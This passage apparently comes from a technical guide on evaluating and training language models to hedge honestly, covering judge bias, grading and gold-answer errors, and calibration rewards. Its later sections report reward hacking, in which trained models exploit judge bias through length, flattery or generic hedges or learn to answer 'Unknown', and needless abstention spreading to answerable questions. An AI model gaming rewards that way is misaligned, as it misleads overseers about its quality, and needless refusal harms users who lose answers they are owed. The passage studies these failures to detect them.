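Once every claim has a verdict, an evaluator can measure whether the hedges in a long answer fall on the incorrect claims. *LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) names two ways hedging in long answers can go wrong: "uncertainty suppression", in which a model doesn't express its uncertainty, and "uncertainty misalignment", in which it expresses uncertainty in the wrong places. Suppression lowers the hedge-when-wrong rate, and misalignment narrows the gap between the hedge-when-wrong and hedge-when-right rates. In the Canberra answer these rates are 33% and 14%, which gives an AUROC of about 0.60.

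A finer measure needs a confidence score for each claim. *Reinforcement Learning for Better Verbalized Confidence in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains models to write one after each statement. If an answer doesn't include these scores, the judge can rate how decisively it states each claim, as in *MetaFaith*. The evaluator can then treat that rating as the model's stated confidence and calculate a Brier score by comparing it with the checklist's verdicts.

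Suppose readers take an assertion as 100% confidence and each hedge in the Canberra answer as 60%. The table gives the Brier score for the 10 checkable claims as the model worded them and for three other wordings.

| Wording | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| As written | 0.252 |
| Assert everything | 0.300 |
| Hedge everything | 0.220 |
| Hedge only the three wrong claims | 0.108 |

The two hedges improve the score slightly over asserting every claim, but hedging every claim would have scored even better because the Brier score penalizes the two confident errors so heavily. Reports should therefore give the Brier score for a long answer alongside the two hedging rates, both of which would have been 100% if the model had hedged every claim.

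## Checks on judges and gold answers

Evaluators rely on a judge's labels to measure how often a model is wrong, so the judge's mistakes can distort the measured error rate. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong, and the judge mislabels 5% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. On average, the judge labels 47.5 of the 50 wrong answers as wrong, along with 47.5 of the 950 right answers. The reported error rate is therefore 9.5% instead of 5%, and half of the answers reported as wrong are actually right.

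Judge mistakes make up a larger share of the answers marked wrong when the model is better, because there are fewer real errors and more right answers to mislabel. The table assumes the same judge throughout.

| True error rate | Reported error rate | Share of reported errors that are the judge's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 23% | 17% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 84% |

The judge's mistakes also make improvements look smaller than they are. If a new version of a model halves its error rate from 5% to 2.5%, the reported rate falls only from 9.5% to about 7.3%.

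### Correcting the reported error rate

An evaluator can correct for these mistakes by measuring how often the judge makes them. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the judge labels wrong, and specificity is the share of right answers that it labels right. If e is the true error rate, then

reported rate = e × sensitivity + (1 − e) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for e gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

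In the example, this is (0.095 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.045/0.90, or 5%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

The formula requires sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1, which means the judge must be more likely to label an answer wrong when it is wrong than when it is right. Both figures must also come from answers like those in the test, because a judge that handles names and dates well may do badly on long or hedged answers.

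Checking a judge takes a large sample, especially when the model being tested is accurate. Suppose people check 200 right answers and find that the judge labelled 10 of them wrong. The judge's estimated specificity is 95%, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from 91% to 97%. If the judge labels 9.5% of the model's answers wrong and has a sensitivity of 95%, the model's corrected error rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to about 7%.

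Mislabelled answers also distort the hedging rates. Suppose the model with 50 wrong answers hedges 60% of them and 10% of its right answers. About half of the answers labelled wrong are really right, and the model hedges only 10% of those, so the measured hedge-when-wrong rate falls to 35%. The hedge-when-right rate stays at about 10%. The AUROC of the hedges drops from 0.75 to 0.62, which understates how useful they are.

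An evaluator can undo this by applying the correction separately to the hedged and unhedged answers. The judge labels 26.6% of the 125 hedged answers wrong, which the formula corrects to 24%, or 30 answers. The same correction gives 20 wrong answers among the unhedged ones, so 30 of the 50 wrong answers are hedged, which matches the true 60%. If the judge's error rates differ between hedged and unhedged answers, each group needs its own sensitivity and specificity.

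### Judges that mark down hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether judges treat confident and hedged answers differently. Its benchmark, EMBER, starts with 2,000 answers to trivia questions from GPT-4 and New Bing, which people had already labelled right or wrong. GPT-4o added a phrase to each answer without changing its content, expressing certainty in one version ("I am confident") and doubt in another ("I'm not sure"). Five language models then judged all the versions against the gold answers.

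The table shows how often each judge accepted GPT-4's right answers.

| Judge | No added phrase | Certainty added | Doubt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

The GPT-4-turbo figures are calculated from the separate results for the two question sets, because the paper's combined row seems to swap right and wrong answers. In those results, GPT-4-turbo marks down hedged right answers as the other judges do, although the paper calls it an exception that prefers answers with added phrases.

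Llama-3-8B was the worst affected. On Natural Questions, one of the two question sets, the share of right answers it accepted fell from 91% to 54%. Its rejection of wrong answers rose from 47% to 87% across both sets, but only because it rejected more answers that sounded doubtful, whether right or wrong.

Some of those rejections are defensible. About a fifth of the added expressions of doubt are "Seems unlikely", "I don't know" or "I cannot provide a definitive answer". Combining one of these with an answer is contradictory, and AA-Omniscience would count some such replies as abstentions. Added doubt affected people less, though. Nine annotators, three for each version, compared 100 of the answers with the gold answers, and their accuracy was 87.3% without an added phrase and 87.0% with doubt.

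A judge with this bias can make random hedging look informative. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and hedges 20% of its answers at random. If GPT-4o judged those answers with the error rates it had on GPT-4's answers, the model would appear to hedge 30% of its wrong answers and 16% of its right ones. That gives an AUROC of 0.57, the same as for the hedging rates Sadi and colleagues measured. Their judges were people, so this bias probably doesn't explain their result, but it could easily produce a similar one in a study that used a language model as the judge.

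The bias also affects rankings based on which of two replies a judge prefers. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of comparisons when neither hedged, but only 22.8% when expressions of doubt were added to its replies. A developer who chose models this way would tend to remove hedges, justified or not.

The researchers tried two remedies on Llama-3-70B. One was to warn the model in the prompt that such phrases may be deceptive, and the other was to tell it to reason before deciding. Both helped when the judge chose between two replies, but reasoning made the problem worse when it judged single answers. With reasoning, adding doubt to right answers lowered the judge's acceptance of them by 13.6 points, compared with 3.0 points without reasoning.

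All five judges are now old, so their weaknesses are little guide to the size of the bias in a current model. But an evaluator can easily repeat the test by taking a few hundred answers that people have confirmed as right, adding a hedge to each, and counting how many verdicts change.

### An audit that had to be regraded

Grading rules that don't use a language model can be just as misleading. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* tested one model from each of six laboratories on 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the full folder, which also contained irrelevant files, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. With the full folder, 167 wrong answers had a numeric confidence. Of these, 120 (the 72% mentioned earlier) were at 80 or above, and 15 were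 below 50.

A program graded the answers by checking whether they contained the gold answer or a listed variant. It rejected right answers in unlisted forms, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million", a date in another format or a stock ticker in place of the company's name. Accepting these equivalents, with no other change to the grading, corrected 46 verdicts.

The author then reviewed 84 answers without seeing which model had written them or the program's verdicts. He also found that two of the 41 questions were faulty. A third question had a gold answer that included a detail the question never asked for. Only 12 of its 36 answers got credit, all from three laboratories whose models happened to mention the detail. The program therefore scored models differently for a reason unrelated to accuracy.

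Here is how the main findings changed:

| Finding | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers with confidence of 80 or more | 72% | about 50% |
| Models with a clear fall in accuracy when evidence was buried | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Share of questions missed by any model that at least four models missed | 47% | 14% |
| Average correlation between two models' results | 0.43 | 0.21 |

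The first share fell because many of the confident answers marked wrong were right but in a form the gold answers didn't list, and models are usually confident when they are right. For the share to fall from 72% to 50%, at least 70 or so of the 167 answers must have dropped out of the count.

It is still true that the models gave many wrong answers with high confidence and tended to fail on the same questions, though the exact shares depend on the grading. The finding about buried evidence is now much weaker, and removing the two faulty questions was enough to weaken it, even without changing the grading program. The paper doesn't rank the models because nearly all the differences between them when the evidence was buried could be due to chance.

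The revised figures aren't final either. The 50%, 14% and 0.21 come from an automated regrading, and when the author checked 34 of the verdicts it had raised, he found 4 too lenient. He was the only human reviewer and had also designed the study. He confirmed all 25 of the sampled answers that both graders had accepted, but finding no errors in 25 answers is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 13%.

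### How strict grading favours the wrong confidence score

Grading errors can also lead a developer to replace good confidence scores with bad ones. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) examines a common procedure in which a developer chooses between a model's stated confidence and several replacements, such as a constant or a corrected version fitted to past answers. The developer calculates the Brier score of each option on graded answers and keeps the option with the lowest.

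Feng and colleagues asked two models 300 trivia questions and graded the answers by exact match, which accepts an answer only if its wording matches a gold answer. They used some of the questions to fit and choose the confidence scores, then tested the chosen scores on 141 other answers that people had labelled right or wrong. The chosen scores beat the models' original confidence by 0.239 Brier points when graded by exact match, but were 0.103 points worse when graded by the human labels.

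Exact match had rejected 48 of the 115 right answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The models' accuracy was 48% by exact match and 82% by human grading, so exact match made well-founded confidence look excessive. The replacements lowered that confidence. If a system showed only answers with a confidence of at least 80%, using the replacements would withhold 57 more right answers and only 8 more wrong ones per 100 answers.

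In one example, the model gave a right answer with 100% confidence, and the correction lowered that confidence to 72%. Because the answer was right, the original confidence has a Brier score of 0 and the corrected confidence has a score of (0.72 − 1)² = 0.08. But exact match marked the answer wrong, which changes the scores to 1 and 0.72² = 0.52 and makes the correction look much better than the original when it is actually worse.

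In general, if a and b are two confidence scores for the same answer, s is the grader's label and Y the true one, the grading error shifts the difference between their Brier scores by

−2(a − b)(s − Y)

The shift is zero if the label is right or if a and b are equal. Errors in one direction add up if the same one of the two scores is lower on each mislabeled answer. Two graders with the same overall accuracy can therefore lead to opposite choices, so reporting only how often a grader agrees with people isn't enough.

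The reversal was less clear when Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 255 new questions. The chosen score was only 0.017 points worse by the human labels, a difference that could be due to chance. The pilot shows that strict grading can reverse the choice, but not how often.

### Grading with a factual note

Feng and colleagues then built a grader, FactForm, that can accept right answers missing from the gold list. Before grading, a language model searches Wikipedia using only the question and writes a short factual note. It never sees the answer at this stage, so a plausible wrong answer can't influence the search. A judge then fills in a form about the answer, and a program turns the form into a score between 0 and 1:

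- An answer that matches the gold list gets 1.
- If a single answer doesn't match, it gets 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it.
- If the note doesn't settle the matter, a less precise answer than the gold gets 0.85 and an incomplete one 0.6. For a different answer, the judge uses its own knowledge and gives 0.75 for correct, 0.5 for unsure and 0 for incorrect.
- A false statement about the very thing the question asks cuts the score to a quarter.

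The final score also gives 10% weight to the judge's own estimate of whether the answer is right, which helps rank answers with the same form.

The researchers tested FactForm on 998 answers from EVOUNA, which also supplied EMBER's answers, and had people label 400 of them. The table compares FactForm with exact match and an ordinary judge that was given only the gold answers and had to mark each response right or wrong. All figures are averages, with partial scores counted as partial errors.

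| Grader | Credit lost by right answers | Credit given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82% | 1% |
| Ordinary judge | 20% | 3% |
| FactForm | 8% | 7% |

FactForm rejects far fewer right answers than the ordinary judge but accepts more wrong ones. This is usually a good trade-off when measuring confident errors in an accurate model. At these rates, if 5% of a model's answers were wrong, its reported error rate would be about 24% with the ordinary judge and 12% with FactForm.

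Those rates wouldn't apply to most tests, however. Feng and colleagues drew about equal numbers of answers that EVOUNA marks right and wrong, which over-represents right answers missing from the gold list. A test with complete gold lists would have fewer false rejections. On answers that EVOUNA marks right, the ordinary judge was more accurate than FactForm, and it costs $0.0008 per answer, compared with $0.0034 for FactForm.

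The note can be wrong too. One system answered 9 instead of 8 when asked which number on the Beaufort wind scale means a gale. FactForm accepted the answer because the note loosely defined a gale as spanning 8 and 9. Results also depend on the model that fills in the form. When GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, FactForm was no more accurate than ordinary judges on the answers that all of them scored.

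Feng and colleagues also have not shown that FactForm leads to better choices of confidence score. It led to the best choice on their earlier questions, but they had used those answers to develop it. On the new EVOUNA answers, it led to the same choice as most of the other graders, and that score performed slightly worse than the best one.

### Errors in the gold answers

Even a perfect judge gives wrong verdicts when the gold answers are wrong. EVOUNA's gold answer to "What is the largest city in Ohio?" is Cleveland, but Columbus is now larger. A model that answers "Columbus" with 99% confidence therefore loses 3.62 points on the Behavioral Alignment Score instead of gaining 0.99.

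Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers that EVOUNA marks wrong are factually right, while only about 4% of those it marks right are factually wrong. In their pilot, they also audited the gold lists of 52 questions from three widely used trivia sets and found 38 acceptable and 11 partly wrong. They couldn't settle the other 3. One question asked for both the source and the end of a river, but its gold answer gave only the end. These sets are several years old, and newer ones may be cleaner, but an evaluator should check first.

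An evaluator can find gold errors most efficiently by checking questions where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the gold answer. A person then has to look up the fact, since models can share a misconception. This search won't find gold errors that match the models' own mistakes, so the evaluator should also check a random sample of the other questions. Questions about facts that can change should include the date they refer to.

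After correcting the gold answers and rescoring the models, the evaluator should publish both the original and the corrected results, so that readers can see which conclusions depended on the errors.

Some questions are faulty even though their gold answer is true. Four of the 52 audited questions were ambiguous, and others have several right answers, but the gold list may contain only one of them. Rewriting the question so that only one answer fits solves both problems.

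Confidence methods can perform differently on questions with several right answers than on questions with one, even when the gold list is complete. Goloburda and colleagues compared 16 ways of estimating a model's confidence, using a score that is 0 for rejecting answers at random and 1 for rejecting the worst ones first. Asking the model for its confidence came second on questions with a unique answer, at 0.61, but last on questions with several right answers, at 0.26, although the judge accepted any of them. If a benchmark mixes the two types without labelling them, its ranking of confidence methods could therefore depend on its share of multi-answer questions.

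### Replies that name two candidates

Replies such as "It's either Canberra or Sydney" need a rule of their own. Suppose a model is 60% sure of Canberra and 30% sure of Sydney, and that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Answering "Canberra" has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The expected score for naming both depends on the rule:

| How the judge treats two candidates | Expected score |
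|---|---|
| Right if either is right | 0.8 |
| As an abstention | 0 |
| Each as half an answer | −0.1 |
| Always wrong | −1 |

Under the first rule, a model could list every large city in Australia and score almost 1. Treating such a reply as an abstention, as AA-Omniscience does in one example, removes the incentive to list candidates. Counting each of two candidates as half an answer also removes it, because the average of their scores can never be higher than the better candidate's score.

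FactForm instead gives about a quarter of the credit to any reply that names several candidates without choosing, whether or not one of them is right. As a training reward, this rule would encourage a model to add a second guess whenever it was less than about 25% sure of its first. The rule also seems too harsh on many of these replies, since the human annotators judged 69% of them correct. It made little difference to the results because only about 2% of the answers named several candidates without choosing.

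None of these rules accounts for what the reader learns from such a reply. "Canberra or Sydney" doesn't answer the question, but it narrows the search to two cities and has a 90% chance of including the right one. For a study of hedging, it is best to label such replies separately and report the share that include the right answer. The evaluator can then try different scoring rules without grading everything again.

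### Validating a judge

A good validation starts with written definitions and rulings on awkward cases, such as a reply with two candidate answers, a hedge on a side remark or a guess after "I don't know". People then label a sample of replies. A random sample contains mostly easy cases, so Feng and colleagues labelled all 167 answers on which FactForm disagreed with an ordinary judge, plus 233 of the remaining 831. Their estimates count each of those 233 as about 3.6 answers so that the difficult cases don't weigh too heavily.

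Two people should label every reply without seeing the model's name, the judge's verdict or each other's labels. In the FactForm study, the two annotators also didn't see the gold answers. They looked up the facts themselves, recorded a source for each label and didn't use language models. A third person settled the 44 disagreements. Labelling 400 short answers took one annotator about 11 hours and the other about 7.

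Agreement between annotators shows how far to trust the labels. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.85 on the random answers but only 0.50 on those where the graders had disagreed. One annotator was also stricter, labelling 113 answers wrong while the other labelled 88 wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison using each annotator's labels for the disputed answers, and FactForm stayed ahead both times.

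A judge should score correctness and hedging in separate passes. For correctness, it should get the answer with the hedges removed, so that "I think it might be Sydney" becomes "Sydney". For hedging, it should get the original wording without the gold answer, because evidence that the answer is wrong could affect its rating of how confident the answer sounds. The edited answers need a spot check too, since careless editing can turn "It's unlikely to be Sydney" into "Sydney".

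The results should include agreement for each label, because overall agreement can be high even when the judge fails completely on a rare label. Suppose people label 900 replies as asserted and 100 as hedged, and the judge recognises only 20 of the hedged ones but makes no other mistakes. Overall agreement is 92%, yet the judge misses 80% of the hedges. For each label, the evaluator should report how many of the human-labelled cases the judge found and how many of the judge's own labels were correct. The Epistemic Honesty Quotient's classifier, for example, was much worse at recognising hedges than at separating restraint from assertion. Counting the labels is also worthwhile, as the relabelled clarification requests in *Wrong with Confidence* showed.

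Evaluators need the same figures for each family of models. Suppose two models each get 10% of their answers wrong, and the judge catches 95% of the errors. If it also rejects 3% of the right answers from one and 8% from the other, their reported error rates are 12.2% and 16.7%, a difference that comes entirely from the judge. The judge might penalise one model's formatting or favour replies from its own family, a bias that Feng and colleagues list among the known faults of language-model judges.

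Running the judge twice reveals random changes in its verdicts, and averaging several runs reduces them. Averaging can't remove mistakes that the judge makes every time, such as rejecting a right answer that isn't on the gold list. In earlier graders that Feng and colleagues tested, 79% to 89% of the answers labelled "cannot judge" were right, so leaving them out would also make a model look less accurate than it is.

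For an accurate model, estimating the judge's specificity closely enough for the correction formula takes a lot of work. People would have to check about 1,800 right answers to know a specificity of 95% to within 1 point. It takes less work to have them check every answer that the judge labels wrong. In the example at the start of this section, that is 95 answers out of 1,000, which would take each annotator less than three hours at the pace of the FactForm study. They would find that 47.5 of these answers are right and 47.5 are wrong, giving an error rate of 4.75%, close to the true 5%. Checking a random sample of the other 905 answers would then show whether the judge is missing many more errors than expected.

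## Training experiments: when the measure becomes the target

A benchmark score measures how a model behaves, but if a developer uses it as a reward in training, it also changes that behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. The adjustment depends only on the scores, so if an honest "I don't know" and a wrong guess get the same score, training does not favour the honest reply.

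A loophole in a benchmark does no harm if no model uses it. But during training, a model that uses it by chance a few times may learn to do so regularly, because each reward makes the behaviour more common in the next round.

### Rewarding three outcomes

The simplest reward for honest uncertainty gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the same scoring that the AA-Omniscience index uses. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with this reward on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and compared it with a binary reward that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know".

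Their training method compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. The "advantage" of an answer is

(its reward − the group's mean reward)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets 2 right and 4 wrong, and abstains twice. The mean reward is −0.25, so abstaining, at 0, is better than average and becomes more common. With 4 right and 2 wrong, the mean is 0.25 and abstaining becomes less common. Abstention therefore grows on questions where wrong answers outnumber right ones, which matches the 50% threshold for a penalty of 1. Under the binary reward, an abstention never scores better than a wrong guess.

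The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, when it could also read retrieved web pages.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Three-outcome reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

Compared with the binary reward, the three-outcome reward led to about 4 fewer right answers per 100 questions and 20 fewer wrong ones.

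Wei and colleagues conclude that the TruthRL model abstains only when it lacks the knowledge to answer. Their main evidence is a subset of hard questions that almost no method got right. The TruthRL model abstained on 84.5% of them, while the model trained with the binary reward answered nearly all of them wrong. But these questions can't show whether the TruthRL model also abstains when it knows the answer, because a model that abstained on everything would do even better on them.

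In other results, abstention did spread to some questions the model could answer. When Qwen2.5-7B had no web pages to read, its average accuracy on four question sets fell from 22.7% to 18.6% after TruthRL training, while the binary reward raised it to 28.6%. The effect was largest on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. Abstentions there rose from about 15% to 91%, and accuracy fell from 7.9% to 3.6%. Wrong answers fell from 76.7% to 5.3%, so most of the new abstentions still replaced errors.

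R-Tuning, an older method, caused much more abstention outside the training task than TruthRL did. It fine-tunes the model to write "I don't know" for every question that it failed in all of 256 attempts. After this training on CRAG, the model abstained on 91.3% of the simple mathematics problems in GSM8K, and the share it got right fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The TruthRL model abstained on only 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

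### What an abstention is worth

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns u points, answering has a higher expected reward only when p is above (1 + u)/2, which gives the thresholds below.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

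Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 replaced about 6 right answers and 4 wrong ones with abstentions. Around 63% of the replaced answers were right, which is within the 50% to 75% range that the two thresholds imply. The models came from separate training runs, so this is only a rough check.

Wei and colleagues say the model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining did so excessively, but they compared all three models on a score that gives no points for abstaining. If the test also gave half a point for each abstention, that model would come first, with 51.6 against 49.2 for the model trained with a reward of 0. The model trained with −0.5 guessed too often even under the scoring it was trained on. If the test deducted half a point for each abstention, it would score 23.1, compared with 25.2 for the model trained with 0.

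The grader had a larger effect than any of these choices. When a simple rule-based grader replaced the language model during training, the model's wrong answers fell to 3.6% and its right answers to zero, so it must have abstained on about 96% of the questions. The likely cause is that the rule rejected many right answers. If a grader accepts a share a of right answers and no wrong ones, an answer has an expected reward of 2ap − 1, which is above zero only when

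p > 1/(2a)

If the grader accepts 60% of right answers, the model should answer only when it is more than 83% sure. If the grader accepts fewer than half, the model does best by abstaining even when it is certain.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A model can also learn to put a number on its doubt. RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, is a method that Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built from accuracy and the Brier score. With stated confidence s, and Z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

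Z − (s − Z)²

With honest confidence, the expected score is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model scores best by giving its most probable answer and stating its real confidence. A model that is 60% sure of "Canberra" earns 0.36 points on average for saying so, but 0 for "Vienna" at 0% confidence. The Brier score alone creates an incentive to be wrong on purpose, which the point for correctness removes.

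Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two paragraphs. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets, including ones on trivia, science and mathematics.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
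| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training on correctness alone made calibration worse on the other sets, while RLCR roughly halved the original calibration error there, to 0.21. That is still a large error, and on unfamiliar subjects the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

Much of the gain on HotpotQA came from lower confidence overall. RLCR reduced the Brier score from 0.53 to 0.21, but a model with the same 62.1% accuracy that always stated 62.1% confidence would score about 0.235. The AUROC of 0.69 shows that RLCR's stated confidence carries some information about which answers are correct, but not much.

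The reward improved calibration more than the prompt did. Asking the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was just 0.09 even when it was told to skip that analysis.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used the log score as the reward, with its sign reversed so that higher is better. On its own, this would also reward deliberate errors, so they applied it only to the model's confidence score, from 0 to 10. The model writes its answer first, and training treats that answer as fixed.

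On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, this training reduced the calibration error of Llama 3 8B from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86. Accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On the medical questions in MedQA, calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, the trained model ranked its answers better, with AUROC rising from 0.54 to 0.64, but its calibration error hardly changed (0.28 before and 0.29 after).

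Both experiments measure only the confidence that the model gives on request, which may not match the wording of its ordinary replies.

### When "Unknown" earns more than an answer

Small changes to such a reward can bring the loophole back. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed this by training Qwen2.5-3B with many reward formulas. When the reward was the Brier score or the log score alone, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four question sets. When a reward allowed it, the model sometimes just replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

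Adding a point for correctness isn't always enough. If the Brier term counts double, the expected reward for an honest answer is p(2p − 1), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is negative when p is below 50%, so the model earns more by giving up and reporting 0% confidence. If the log score replaces the Brier term at its normal weight, giving up is better whenever p is below about 65%. The table shows accuracy on a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lack the paragraphs needed to answer them.

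| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the double Brier term, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. The damage also varied between question sets. On BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, neither of the two faulty rewards lowered accuracy by more than 6 points at any difficulty level. On DeepMath, another mathematics set, both reduced it to almost zero. A developer who tested them only on BigMath would probably have judged them safe.

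Tan and colleagues prove that a family of rewards avoids this incentive to fail. Each reward is a weighted average of the penalty score over all thresholds, as in the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), and the weights can be any non-negative values. Training can still work poorly without the incentive. When they used the BAS formula as the reward, accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions was 33.1%, compared with 53.1% when they rewarded only correctness. On the other three sets, the difference was less than 3 points.

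### Fine-tuning on faithful hedges

Developers can teach hedging without using a reward. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, researchers ask a model the same question ten times. For each answer, they count how many of the other nine don't contradict it and add a phrase that reflects the count, from "impossible" to "certain". They then fine-tune the model on the hedged answers. Because all ten answers go into the training data, the model should keep giving each one about as often as before, now with a suitable hedge.

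The experiment used 5,654 questions from PopQA, which asks about mostly obscure facts. In the more successful version, another model worked the hedge into the sentence instead of adding it at the end. OLMo2 13B's cMFG score, which compares wording with internal confidence, rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA and reached 0.76 and 0.77 on two other question sets. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 points. The fine-tuned model hedged even when the prompt didn't mention uncertainty.

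The hedges are less useful than the score suggests. On PopQA, 54% of the model's answers contained "impossible" or "almost impossible", as in "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." A reader would be better off with "I don't know". About 22% of the answers included the right answer, but only 1.8% were "certain", so at least roughly nine in ten of the right answers came with some expression of doubt. By the two-level measure, this is close to blanket hedging. The strength of the hedge still varies with the model's confidence, so an evaluator should report accuracy for each phrase.

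### Checklists and judges as rewards

When training models to write long answers, developers often base the reward on a checklist. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The model being trained can raise this reward without giving better answers, either because the judge makes mistakes or because the checklist leaves something out.

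*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the problem with incomplete checklists by comparing a trained model with the version before training. Leading models preferred the trained version when judging with the checklist, but judges of the same class preferred the original when comparing overall quality without it. If a checklist contains only facts to include, for example, a model can meet every criterion while becoming less precise, relevant or concise. Stronger judges reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

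The judge's mistakes matter most when the model can exploit them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and defines reward hacking as growth in the bias part during training. Adding half a point to every answer causes no trouble when training compares answers with each other, but adding it only for length, flattery or claims about the answer's own quality rewards the model for producing them.

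*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests for this by grading the model's answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. Suppose the training judge accepts 7 of 10 criteria at the start and the stronger judge accepts 6 of those 7. Later, the training judge accepts 9 and the stronger judge still accepts only 6. The reward has risen, but the whole increase is probably the training judge's error. A growing gap is the warning sign, because a constant gap could mean only that one judge is stricter.

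These experiments are about answer quality in general, so applying them to hedging involves some guesswork. Training a model with a judge that marks down hedged answers, as several older judges did in the EMBER tests, would probably teach it to stop hedging. Bani-Harouni and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models (models trained to predict human preferences) gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence. A checklist with a point for "acknowledges uncertainty" could instead teach a model to hedge in every answer.

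### Predicted failures and how to catch them

Needless abstention has already happened in training. The other failures below are mostly predictions, because none of these experiments tested for them directly.

A confident-wrong rate should be reported with accuracy and coverage. The model with the rule-based grader gave wrong answers only 3.6% of the time, but its accuracy was 0%. R-Tuning had the lowest error rate of any method on GSM8K, at 6.4%, with an accuracy of 2.4%. Both would look successful if only their error rates were reported. Hedging every answer doesn't change accuracy or coverage, so a developer who rewards a low confident-wrong rate should also track the hedge-when-right rate.

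If the reward is the share of claims that are right, long answers may become shorter or vaguer, because a model can raise that share by dropping doubtful claims or making them less precise. A reward for covering checklist items encourages extra claims instead. An evaluator can count claims before and after training to detect changes in length, and use the precision rule for checklists to catch vague claims.

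A model may also learn to place its hedges where the judge rewards them. If one criterion is that an answer acknowledges uncertainty, a closing sentence such as "Some details may be inaccurate" could satisfy it every time. Scoring the hedge on each claim separately would remove most of the benefit of adding such a sentence.

Training on unanswerable questions can also teach a model to refuse any question in the same style, such as any question about an unfamiliar institute. R-Tuning's result on mathematics problems shows that abstaining can spread far beyond the kind of questions used in training. The best protection is to pair each unanswerable question with an answerable one in the same format. Damani and colleagues did something similar when they removed the relevant paragraphs from some questions but not others. Every question came with eight paragraphs, so the model had to read them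 to find out whether it could answer.

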